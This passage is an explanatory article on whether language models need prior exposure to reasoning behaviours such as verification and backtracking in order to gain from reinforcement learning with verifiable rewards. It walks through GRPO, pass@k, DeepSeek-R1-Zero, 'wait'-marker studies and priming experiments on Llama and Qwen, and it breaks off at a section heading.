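# Pretraining exposure to reasoning behaviours as a precondition for gains from reinforcement learning

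## How language models are trained on text and then on rewards

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the answers, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or running a program against its tests.

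RLVR has raised scores in mathematics and programming quickly for some models and hardly at all for others of similar size. In one much-discussed comparison, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family pulled far ahead of one from Meta's Llama family under the same training. One explanation is that the models had earlier been trained on different text. Hard problems call for habits such as verification (checking a result against the conditions of the problem) and backtracking (dropping a failed approach and trying another). On this view, rewards can strengthen these habits if a model has already learned them from its training text, but otherwise have little to strengthen. Exposure to reasoning behaviours would then be a precondition for gains from reinforcement learning. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how the training works.

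### One problem, four stages

One school problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which has the roots 3 and −2. Only 3 solves the original equation, because at x = −2 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2. A solver who checks both roots in the original equation answers 3, while one who skips the check adds the roots and answers 1.

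In pretraining, the model processes web pages, books and code, and at each position the training adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual next token more probable. A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the figure for recent production systems at hundreds to thousands. The text includes forum threads about equations like ours, in which some people test −2 and reject it and others forget to test it. The model learns to imitate both, because nothing in pretraining favours the right answer as such.

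A model at this point may respond to a question by writing another one, as if continuing a worksheet, instead of answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several such models 500 questions from the MATH dataset. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably when a template framed the question as part of a conversation. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, so the researchers suspected that these models' pretraining text already contained questions joined to answers.

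In mid-training, the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower mixture. The term has no standard definition; *OctoThinker* (2025) reportedly traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) covers any phase between pretraining and later fine-tuning, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that uses more specialised material such as code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions. *ReMiT* (2026) adds that the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls quickly to almost zero during this stage. In our equation example, worked algebra now makes up far more of what the model reads, and so, perhaps, do passages in which people check their roots. A model that has been through both stages still counts as a base model because it has only ever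 predicted text, so a base model has not necessarily been trained only on ordinary web pages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a problem and a good answer. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the tokens now come from answers that somebody wrote or selected. One weakness of SFT, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is that human-written answers often leave out explicit reflection and verification. For example, a solution to our problem may go straight to x = 3 without showing an attempt with −2. A developer can also choose examples that do show such steps, and a short round of SFT on such examples before reinforcement learning is called priming.

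RLVR doesn't use example responses. The model receives the problem and writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, followed by a final number. The checker compares that number with 3 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The trace isn't checked, so testing −2 raises the expected reward only by making the model reach 3 more often, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. Developers are also limited to problems whose answers can be checked reliably. DeepSeek left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics training questions because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

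The order of these stages can vary. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and trained its product model, R1, by alternating between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### A single step of reward training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used to train R1-Zero. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.

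1. The current model writes a group of G answers to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, either 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

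Suppose the model writes four answers to our equation and one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests both roots, gives 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Adds both roots, gives 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Adds both roots, gives 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Factorises wrongly, gives −1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

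(Software differs on how to compute the standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) also raises. Dividing by three instead of four inside it gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.)

Every token of the first answer gets the same 1.73, including the sentence that tests −2, the squaring and any filler. One group isn't enough to tell which sentence made the difference. Over thousands of groups, the test of the roots appears more often in winning answers than in losing ones, so its probability rises. GRPO also limits each update by capping the benefit from moving an answer's probability far from its old value and by penalising drift away from a reference copy of the model.

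Now suppose that all four answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and all four advantages are 0. The model learns nothing from this group, even if one answer was a single slip away from 3 and another was nonsense. Four correct answers also give advantages of 0, though that matters less. Liu and colleagues state more generally that reinforcement learning can't improve a base model that can't produce even one answer that ends correctly, because there is no reward signal.

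Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that got it right. The advantage is 1 when half the group succeeds and 3.87 when one answer in sixteen does. Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias, so their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this reduces the weight of questions that almost every answer got wrong, even though the few correct answers to them may be very useful.

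### Counting success over several attempts

A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries and a model that never solves it look nearly the same on a single attempt, yet only one of them gives GRPO something to reinforce. The usual measure for telling them apart is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way of estimating it. For each problem the evaluator draws n answers, counts the c correct ones, and works out how often a random selection of k from the n would contain at least one of them:

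$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The evaluator then averages over problems. If a model writes ten answers to our equation and two are right, its pass@1 is 0.2. Of the 120 ways to pick three answers from the ten, 56 contain no correct answer, so its pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

A model can solve many more problems when it gets many attempts at each. Chen and colleagues' best code model solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample each, and 77.5% when it needed only one correct program among 100 samples. In one of their worked examples, a model had a 0.005 probability of solving the problem on each attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 39%.

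A rise in pass@1 after reinforcement learning can therefore mean that the model more often gives a correct answer it could already give (sharpening), or that it solves problems it practically never solved before, even in many attempts (extension). An early result pointed towards sharpening. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO on two sets of maths problems. After GRPO, the model's most frequent answer was correct more often, but pass@k had not improved. The researchers thought their narrow choice of training questions and simple sampling might explain this, so the result did not settle the question.

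### What R1-Zero showed

DeepSeek published R1-Zero in January 2025. Its starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining behind it. There was no SFT. The researchers gave the model a template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Pass@1 went from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. (The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* had given 71.0%.)

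People noticed a change in the model's answers, which grew much longer and began to contain what looked like second thoughts. In one published trace, the model is solving an equation with nested roots, similar to our example but harder, when it breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The researchers counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

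I would not lean too hard on those counts. 

The list also includes "but" and "however", and longer answers contain more of every word. The timing of the late spike may also have a mundane cause. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both accuracy and length at that step to the change.

Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out. *DeepSeek-R1* points to two possible sources of that potential, model size and pretraining data. The company first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did, and the researchers attributed the difference to capacity. They also write that DeepSeek-V3-Base's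 pretraining data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, which let the model generate plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the base model wrote reflective passages before any reward training.

Another DeepSeek run, however, showed that a 7-billion-parameter model can gain from the same kind of training without having seen text from reasoning models. The researchers chose Qwen2-Math-7B as the base model because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so would not have seen such models' traces. After training, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Its earlier training data could still have included human-written solutions that check a root or abandon an approach, and presumably included many, since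 the model specialises in mathematics.

### Three meanings of "precondition"

Much of the disagreement over such results comes from the word "precondition", which can carry at least three claims:

- Strictly necessary: without earlier exposure to the behaviours, no amount of reinforcement learning produces the gains.
- Necessary within a realistic training budget: the gains could come without exposure, but only after more sampling than a developer would pay for.
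- Merely helpful: exposure makes the gains faster or larger, and models without it still improve at ordinary cost.

The strict claim is the easiest to refute because one clean counterexample would be enough, though it is hard to confirm that a counterexample is clean when nobody can inspect all of a model's training text. The argument about groups with no correct answer does not establish the strict claim, because it concerns only correct answers, and a model can reach the answer 3 without ever testing a root. A language model also gives practically any sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so a habit that seems to be missing is usually just very rare.

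Whether a behaviour is too rare to reinforce depends on the budget of sampled answers. R1-Zero's run sampled about 5.3 million. A behaviour that the base model shows once in ten thousand answers would have appeared about 500 times in that run, even if training had done nothing to encourage it. One that it shows once in a hundred million would most likely never have appeared. A failed run therefore supports the claim that exposure is necessary within a budget only for runs of about the same size, and a longer run could overturn it. Showing that exposure merely helps requires training otherwise similar models with and without it and finding that both improve. A result can refute strict necessity without refuting necessity within a budget, so each experiment needs to be judged against all three claims.

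## What verification and backtracking are, and where base models got them

An experiment on exposure needs a way to count reasoning behaviours, both in training text and in what a model writes. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues proposed a list of four, which they used to classify pages from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web text, and to prime models before reinforcement learning. In a solution to √(x + 6) = x, with its false root −2, the four might look like this:

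| Behaviour | What the solver does | Example line |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against the conditions of the problem | "At x = −2 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2, so −2 fails." |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach that has failed and tries another | "Guessing values is getting nowhere, so I'll square both sides instead." |
| Subgoal setting | Splits the problem into smaller ones | "First I'll get rid of the root, then I'll solve the quadratic." |
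| Backward chaining | Starts from the wanted result and asks what would produce it | "To factorise x² − x − 6, I need two numbers with product −6 and sum −1." |

Research on base models often lumps verification and backtracking together as "reflection", meaning any passage in which a model goes back over its own reasoning.

### Counting with keywords and with a second model

The simplest way to count reflection is to search answers for phrases that suggest it. Liu and colleagues used fifteen, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "double-check". They left out "wait" and "try again" because those produced too many false hits, but even the stricter list still produces some. One model, asked to find a multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89, planned to try values in order and, if one failed, to "increase k and check again". "Check again" is on the list, so this counts as reflection,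 although the model was describing an ordinary search in which nothing had gone wrong yet. Model families also differ in the phrases they use. Llama models often write "think again", while the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate" or "verify again", so a keyword count partly measures vocabulary.

Researchers can also use a second language model to classify answers by behaviour rather than wording. They give it a definition of the behaviour, often with a few examples, along with the question and the answer to judge, then count the labels it returns. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini choose among four labels: off-topic, an attempt without reflection, an attempt with reflection, and only Python code. This method also produces false positives. Asked for the largest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4, one model started from 496, noted that it is not a multiple of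 3, and stepped down to 492, the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini labelled this as reflection, though the model was only checking multiples of 4 in descending order. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods so that each could filter out the other's mistakes.

An inaccurate classifier can make a trend appear reversed. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote before reinforcement learning and late in it. Ten annotators labelled 60 of the sentences blind. After weighting, their labels implied that 1.3% of sentences revised something before reinforcement learning and 15.9% did late in it. One classifier gave 26.0% and 12.9%, because it reported many revisions in the base model's text that the annotators did not see. Another gave 1.5% and 12.9%, close to the annotators' figures. Those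 figures are imprecise because they come from only 60 sentences (the interval around 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%). Still, the first classifier alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning suppresses revision, when it more likely increased it.

### The marker, the move and the benefit

Many of these mistakes come from confusing the marker, the move and the benefit. The marker is a word such as "wait". The move is a real check or change of approach, such as putting −2 back into the equation. The benefit is a better answer than the model would otherwise have given.

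Kou and colleagues give an example of a model writing "wait" without checking or correcting anything. They compared OLMo-3's solutions to one problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, before reinforcement learning, partway through and at the end. The three solutions were of broadly similar length but contained "wait" 10, 16 and 36 times. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", which at least questions a result. At the end, it also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which only rewrites an already correct value as a fraction.

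A model can also verify or backtrack without using a marker word. In solving our equation, it can reject −2 in a plain sentence that contains no word from any keyword list, and reach 3 as a result. A check that confirms an already correct answer is still verification, even though it has no benefit on that problem.

To see how well the marker tracks real errors, Kou and colleagues took partial solutions whose steps were all correct and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had OLMo-3 continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1% of the versions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for judging how well a signal separates two cases, combines such a pair into one number, the sensitivity:

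$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" became a better sign of an error as well as more frequent. Most uses of it can still follow a correct step, because most steps in a decent solution are correct. If one step in ten contained an error, then at the trained model's rates about three quarters of its "waits" would follow a correct step.

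### How often base models reflect

Reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base matters more than in most base models because R1-Zero was trained from it. Liu and colleagues collected eight answers from the base model to each of their 500 MATH questions, and counted a question if at least one of the eight contained reflection. They found a fair amount of it. One answer about Pascal's triangle, for instance, breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its answers were also longer, which left more room for reflection. Its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for the base model's.

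In R1-Zero, reflection was only weakly linked to accuracy. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight answers, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison used the trained model, so it doesn't show whether reflection helped DeepSeek-V3-Base. It may also understate the benefit. If a model mostly writes "let me recheck" when its working has already gone wrong, reflection could have corrected some answers even where the two groups were equally accurate. Liu and colleagues also allow that reflection may help during training by widening what the model tries.

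Smaller base models can reflect far less. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found reflection in about 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers on MATH-500, or three answers in 500. They then took answers from a version of the model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, cut them off just before a word such as "wait", and had the base model continue them. The base model reflected in 18.6% of these cases, against almost 100% for the fine-tuned model. So its low rate on its own answers is partly due to how rarely it writes the kind of working in which second thoughts come up. The base model may also have been imitating the fine-tuned model's chatty, hesitant style, in which "wait" is a likely next word.

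These rates are hard to compare across studies because Liu and colleagues count questions with at least one reflective answer among eight. If each answer had an independent 0.6% chance of containing reflection, their method would give a rate of 4.7%, almost eight times as high. Even 0.6% is not obviously too rare for reinforcement learning, since at that rate a run as large as R1-Zero's would have contained about 32,000 reflective answers.

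### Planting errors during pretraining

Finished base models can't show when the ability to reflect develops. Essential AI, a company in San Francisco, looked for it in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), its researchers tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, in versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They used six sets of tasks covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Since reflection is sparse in ordinary answers, they provoked it:

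1. They took a question and, in most of the sets, had a stronger model introduce small errors into a correct solution so that it led to a wrong answer.
2. They gave the checkpoint the question and the faulty solution, and added the word "Wait,".
3. They let the checkpoint continue, and recorded whether it reached the right answer and whether it openly acknowledged the error.

A second version of the test used each checkpoint's own faulty solution. To compare checkpoints of the same size on the same questions, the researchers kept only questions that all of them had answered wrongly, which made this version much harder.

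DeepSeek-V3 was the classifier for acknowledged errors. Human annotators confirmed at least 95% of the cases it flagged in each of the three task sets they checked. It flagged only 61% to 76% of the cases the annotators found, so it undercounts acknowledged errors.

The six task sets and 40 checkpoints made 240 combinations. In 231 of them, the checkpoint overcame at least one planted error, and in 154 it overcame at least one of its own. This is a lenient test, because a single success is enough even on a mathematics set with 8,223 items. The researchers also credited every right answer to reflection, even if the text acknowledged no error, although a model can answer a trivia question correctly by ignoring the misleading text and recalling the fact.

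The trends are better evidence. Checkpoints with more pretraining acknowledged planted errors more often on all six sets, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 between the rate and the logarithm of compute. They also reached the right answer more often, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.84. When the errors were the models' own, acknowledgement again rose steadily (0.49 to 0.88), but accuracy was much more weakly correlated with compute, at 0.69 on one of the code sets, about 0.3 on the two mathematics sets and 0.09 on trivia. More pretraining thus improved the models' ability to say that something was wrong much more reliably than their ability to correct it.

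In one early example, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8" after 198 billion tokens, a small fraction of its full training.

The experimenters had supplied that "Wait,", and it did part of the work. On one mathematics set they compared three endings to the faulty solution: nothing added, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," fell between the other two and closely followed a weighted average:

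$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot i_{\text{none}}$$

The weight e is the share of answers in which the checkpoint acknowledged the error after "Wait,". The term i_none is the share of answers that were right, without acknowledging any error, when the experimenters added nothing. As a made-up example, if a checkpoint acknowledges the error 40% of the time, scores 70% when told outright that there is a mistake, and has an i_none of 20%, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. Checkpoints that acknowledged the error after "Wait," did about as well as those told of the mistake, while those that didn't acknowledge it did about as well as when nothing was added. Pretraining increased how often checkpoints acknowledged the error after "Wait,".

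The researchers suspect that once reflection in pretraining passes a critical level, a model is likely to become a good reasoner with further training, but they did not test this. Their results show that a model can learn to respond to "Wait," from what they call organic web data, but not whether it will write the word unprompted.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word through the released stages of OLMo-3's 7-billion-parameter version, using its answers to MATH-500.

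| Point in OLMo-3's training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |

The rate rose a hundredfold during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the training mixture. Annotators judged 15 of 27 uses from mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from pretraining.

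This evidence links the appearance of "wait" to a stage of training, but not to particular documents. Mid-training also changed much else in the data mixture, and nobody has published a version of OLMo-3 that was mid-trained in the same way without the traces. The earlier checkpoint solved almost nothing, so it may seldom have written the kind of working in which a person would stop and say "wait".

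But other base models fit the same explanation. MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, whose developers included reasoning data in pretraining, produce "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate is 0.16 for OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter base, the finished version of one of the models Essential AI tested. The Qwen2.5 bases hardly produce the word, but all four of the newer Qwen3.5 bases that Kou and colleagues measured do, at rates between 0.93 and 1.96. An experiment that starts from one of these newer models therefore uses a model that already produces the marker.

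The contrast in OLMo-2 suggests that ordinary text is enough to teach a model to respond to "wait", but that models learn to write it mostly from text in which a model or person reasons at length. Qwen2.5-32B may be a more extreme case. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps in its working, and a classifier detected revisions 36 percentage points more often than after the neutral word "Next,". But in an audit of such passages, the classifier detected only about a quarter of the revisions that humans identified, and the researchers call the insertion test inconclusive.

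### One base model, trained with rewards or with traces

Qwen2.5-32B is also useful because several groups have trained it further in different ways. Kou and colleagues compared four of the resulting models.

| Model | Training after the base | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Rewards only | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Rewards only | 76.4% | under 0.01 |
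| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on reasoning traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Initial SFT, then rewards | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens and was the most accurate of the four models. Its improvement is harder to measure because the base model's score depended on the prompt template. The base model scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's template, 35.8% with a second and 50.4% with a third, so part of the rise from 10.8% to 91.4% came from learning to work with the template.

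Kou and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, across 18 reward-only runs from nine Qwen and Mistral base models that lacked the marker "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Similar openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place. Of 14 models trained on reasoning traces from bases without the marker, 13 began to write it. The exception opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps", presumably because its traces used different words.

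One of the 18 reward-only runs, General-Reasoner, did produce the marker. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, used "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, because Qwen's developers had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data in its pretraining. Their own run from the same base reached 0.08 per 1,000 early on, then fell back to 0.03. Rewards can evidently make a rare marker more frequent, but not reliably.

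In these runs, 17 models gained from RLVR without writing "wait", so a model doesn't need to write the word to gain. The runs also show that rewards seldom introduce the word into a model that hasn't picked it up from text, at least with this much training. If verification and backtracking behaved the same way, exposure to them would be close to necessary for acquiring them. A keyword search can't show whether they do, because Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, may have been checking its results all along without writing "wait".

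### Rewards on models that already write "wait"

When the base model already uses the marker, training with rewards can make it more frequent. For OLMo-3, the rate rose from 5.07 uses per 1,000 tokens in the base model to 12.68 in the released reward-only version, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.3% to 84.9%. For MiMo-7B, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 and accuracy from 65.8% to 76.4%.

But the change in how often a model writes "wait" depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the OLMo-3 base, without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. After 400 steps, "wait" appeared 0.81 times as often as at the start, compared with 1.58 times in the released run at the same point. Reward training therefore doesn't automatically make "wait" more frequent, and an increase doesn't prove that a model has learned something new.

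In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to use the marker. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write "wait", on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". Afterwards the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not appear once in about three million tokens.

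The marker "Wait," disappeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with the answer limit raised from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. The lower limit could have explained the first disappearance, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached it and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter answers of any kind. Final accuracy was similar in a parallel run that used a different marker, at 66.6% with "Next," and 68.2% with "Wait,".

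GRPO rewards whole answers, so a word tends to become rarer when the answers containing it succeed less often than the others in their group. In these short solutions, "Wait," opened sentences but probably seldom introduced a real check. Getting a model to write such a marker is therefore a poor substitute for teaching it to check its work, and a model that stops using the marker may have lost nothing useful.

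### Is backtracking decorative?

*Backtracking is Decorative* makes the stronger claim that backtracking itself contributes little to the accuracy of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Its experiments found that the change of course is determined before the model writes "Wait" or "Actually", and identified an internal signal that drives it. Removing that signal roughly halved the rate of backtracking but did not change accuracy, across several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning tasks.

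In one model they also traced the parts involved. A sensor and an evaluator, which tracks whether the reasoning so far is correct, feed into a gate, and an actuator then produces the word. The base model already had the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning added only the gate. Zhu and colleagues had found something compatible with this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model rarely reflected on its own, but its internal activity just before a reflective passage differed visibly from its activity at similar points where no reflection followed.

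If the result holds up, it refutes the common assumption that trained models score higher because they visibly change course so often. Other experiments that altered reflection give it mixed support. Zhu and colleagues found that suppressing reflection could shorten answers by over 32% without a significant loss of accuracy, which is consistent with the result. But strengthening reflection raised accuracy by up to 12% on some benchmarks, which is hard to explain if reflection contributes nothing to accuracy. Kou and colleagues cite two studies that suppressed words such as "wait" in already trained models. One found that accuracy suffered, and the other found that reward-trained models lost little accuracy.

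Halving a behaviour is also a weaker test than removing it. Much backtracking may be redundant, like "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", and the half that remained could have included most of the useful cases. Even if the removed half was typical, the drop in score could be too small to detect. If backtracking turns 2% of a model's answers from wrong to right, removing half of it would lower the score by about one percentage point, while a score near 80% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points.

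The result also would not refute the view that models need earlier exposure to reasoning behaviours, because it concerns backtracking in models that have finished training. Trying a second approach could help a model find correct answers early in reinforcement learning, when it still solves few problems, and stop being needed once the model usually takes the right approach first. Verification could matter even if backtracking did not, since a model that tests −2 and rejects it has changed its answer without changing its method. If three of the four parts are present before any rewards, then most of the mechanism for backtracking comes from training on text, as the exposure explanation would predict. It is still unknown whether a model with less of that mechanism would have gained less from the same rewards.

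## Experiments that add or remove the behaviours before reinforcement learning

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides how often they check their work, so comparing two of them can't show that checking is what lets one improve. A more direct test changes how often one base model shows a behaviour, then gives every version the same reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, did this with a small Llama model that had gained little from reinforcement learning, and raised its performance to match a Qwen model of the same size.

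### Qwen and Llama on the same puzzles

Gandhi and colleagues started from the contrast between Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models with about 3 billion parameters each. They trained both on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They chose the game because it depends more on problem-solving than on mathematical knowledge. It also favours the behaviours under study, since most players have to try a combination, compare it with the target and start again.

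Both models were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO compares an answer's reward with a second network's prediction, while GRPO compares it with the group's mean. A correct answer earned 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Each model trained for 250 steps with the same settings, sampling four answers to each of 256 puzzles per step. This gave 256,000 answers per model, about a twentieth of the number in R1-Zero's run, so a rare behaviour had far fewer chances to earn a reward.

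Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, against about 30% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini counted the behaviours in the answers. Qwen verified and backtracked more as its score rose, while Llama hardly did either at any point. Later in the run, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until one worked.

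Before reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters but seldom backtracked, so size alone doesn't produce these behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the initial behaviours are a precondition for effective learning.

The evidence so far is a correlation across two model families. Qwen's gains could have other explanations, such as test questions in its pretraining text or its tendency to improve even under faulty rewards. Llama's score on this game also rose somewhat, even though it showed almost none of the behaviours.

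### Priming Llama with a thousand solved games

To add the behaviours to Llama, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown games. They specified which behaviours Claude should use and forbade the others. They fine-tuned the base model for five passes over 1,000 of the solutions, then ran the same PPO training as before. They used different sets of examples to test different explanations.

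| Examples used for priming | What they test | Llama after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All four behaviours | Whether adding the behaviours helps | Large gain, comparable to Qwen |
| Backtracking, alone or with one other behaviour | Which behaviours matter | Large gain |
| Empty reasoning | Whether fine-tuning on the format is enough | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the full solutions | Whether longer answers are enough | About 30–35% |
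| All four behaviours, wrong final answers only | Whether Llama needs correct solutions | Same as with correct solutions |

The placeholder condition tests whether longer answers alone explain the benefit of priming. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so an answer of several hundred tokens gives it more computation regardless of their content. If that were the whole benefit, filler of the same length should have helped, but Llama stayed at about its unprimed level.

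Priming Qwen with empty reasoning was also close to a removal experiment. Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours during reinforcement learning and did worse. But a model that imitates empty reasoning loses all its written working, including ordinary arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that losing verification or backtracking caused the decline. The Llama experiments have a similar gap, because they compare solutions full of backtracking with no reasoning at all and leave out plain step-by-step solutions without mistakes.

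During reinforcement learning, models primed with all four behaviours came to use verification and backtracking more, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less. But subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the priming examples combined either one with only backtracking. Every priming set that contained any of the behaviours included backtracking, so these runs do not show whether verification would have been enough without it.

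Features other than the four behaviours may also matter. In a Countdown experiment, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) primed Llama-3.2-3B with reasoning written as either a conversation or a monologue. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the model primed with conversations had reached 40% accuracy and the one primed with monologues about 18%. This difference means that the success of priming with the behaviours can depend partly on how the examples present them.

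### Why wrong solutions work and mismatched ones don't

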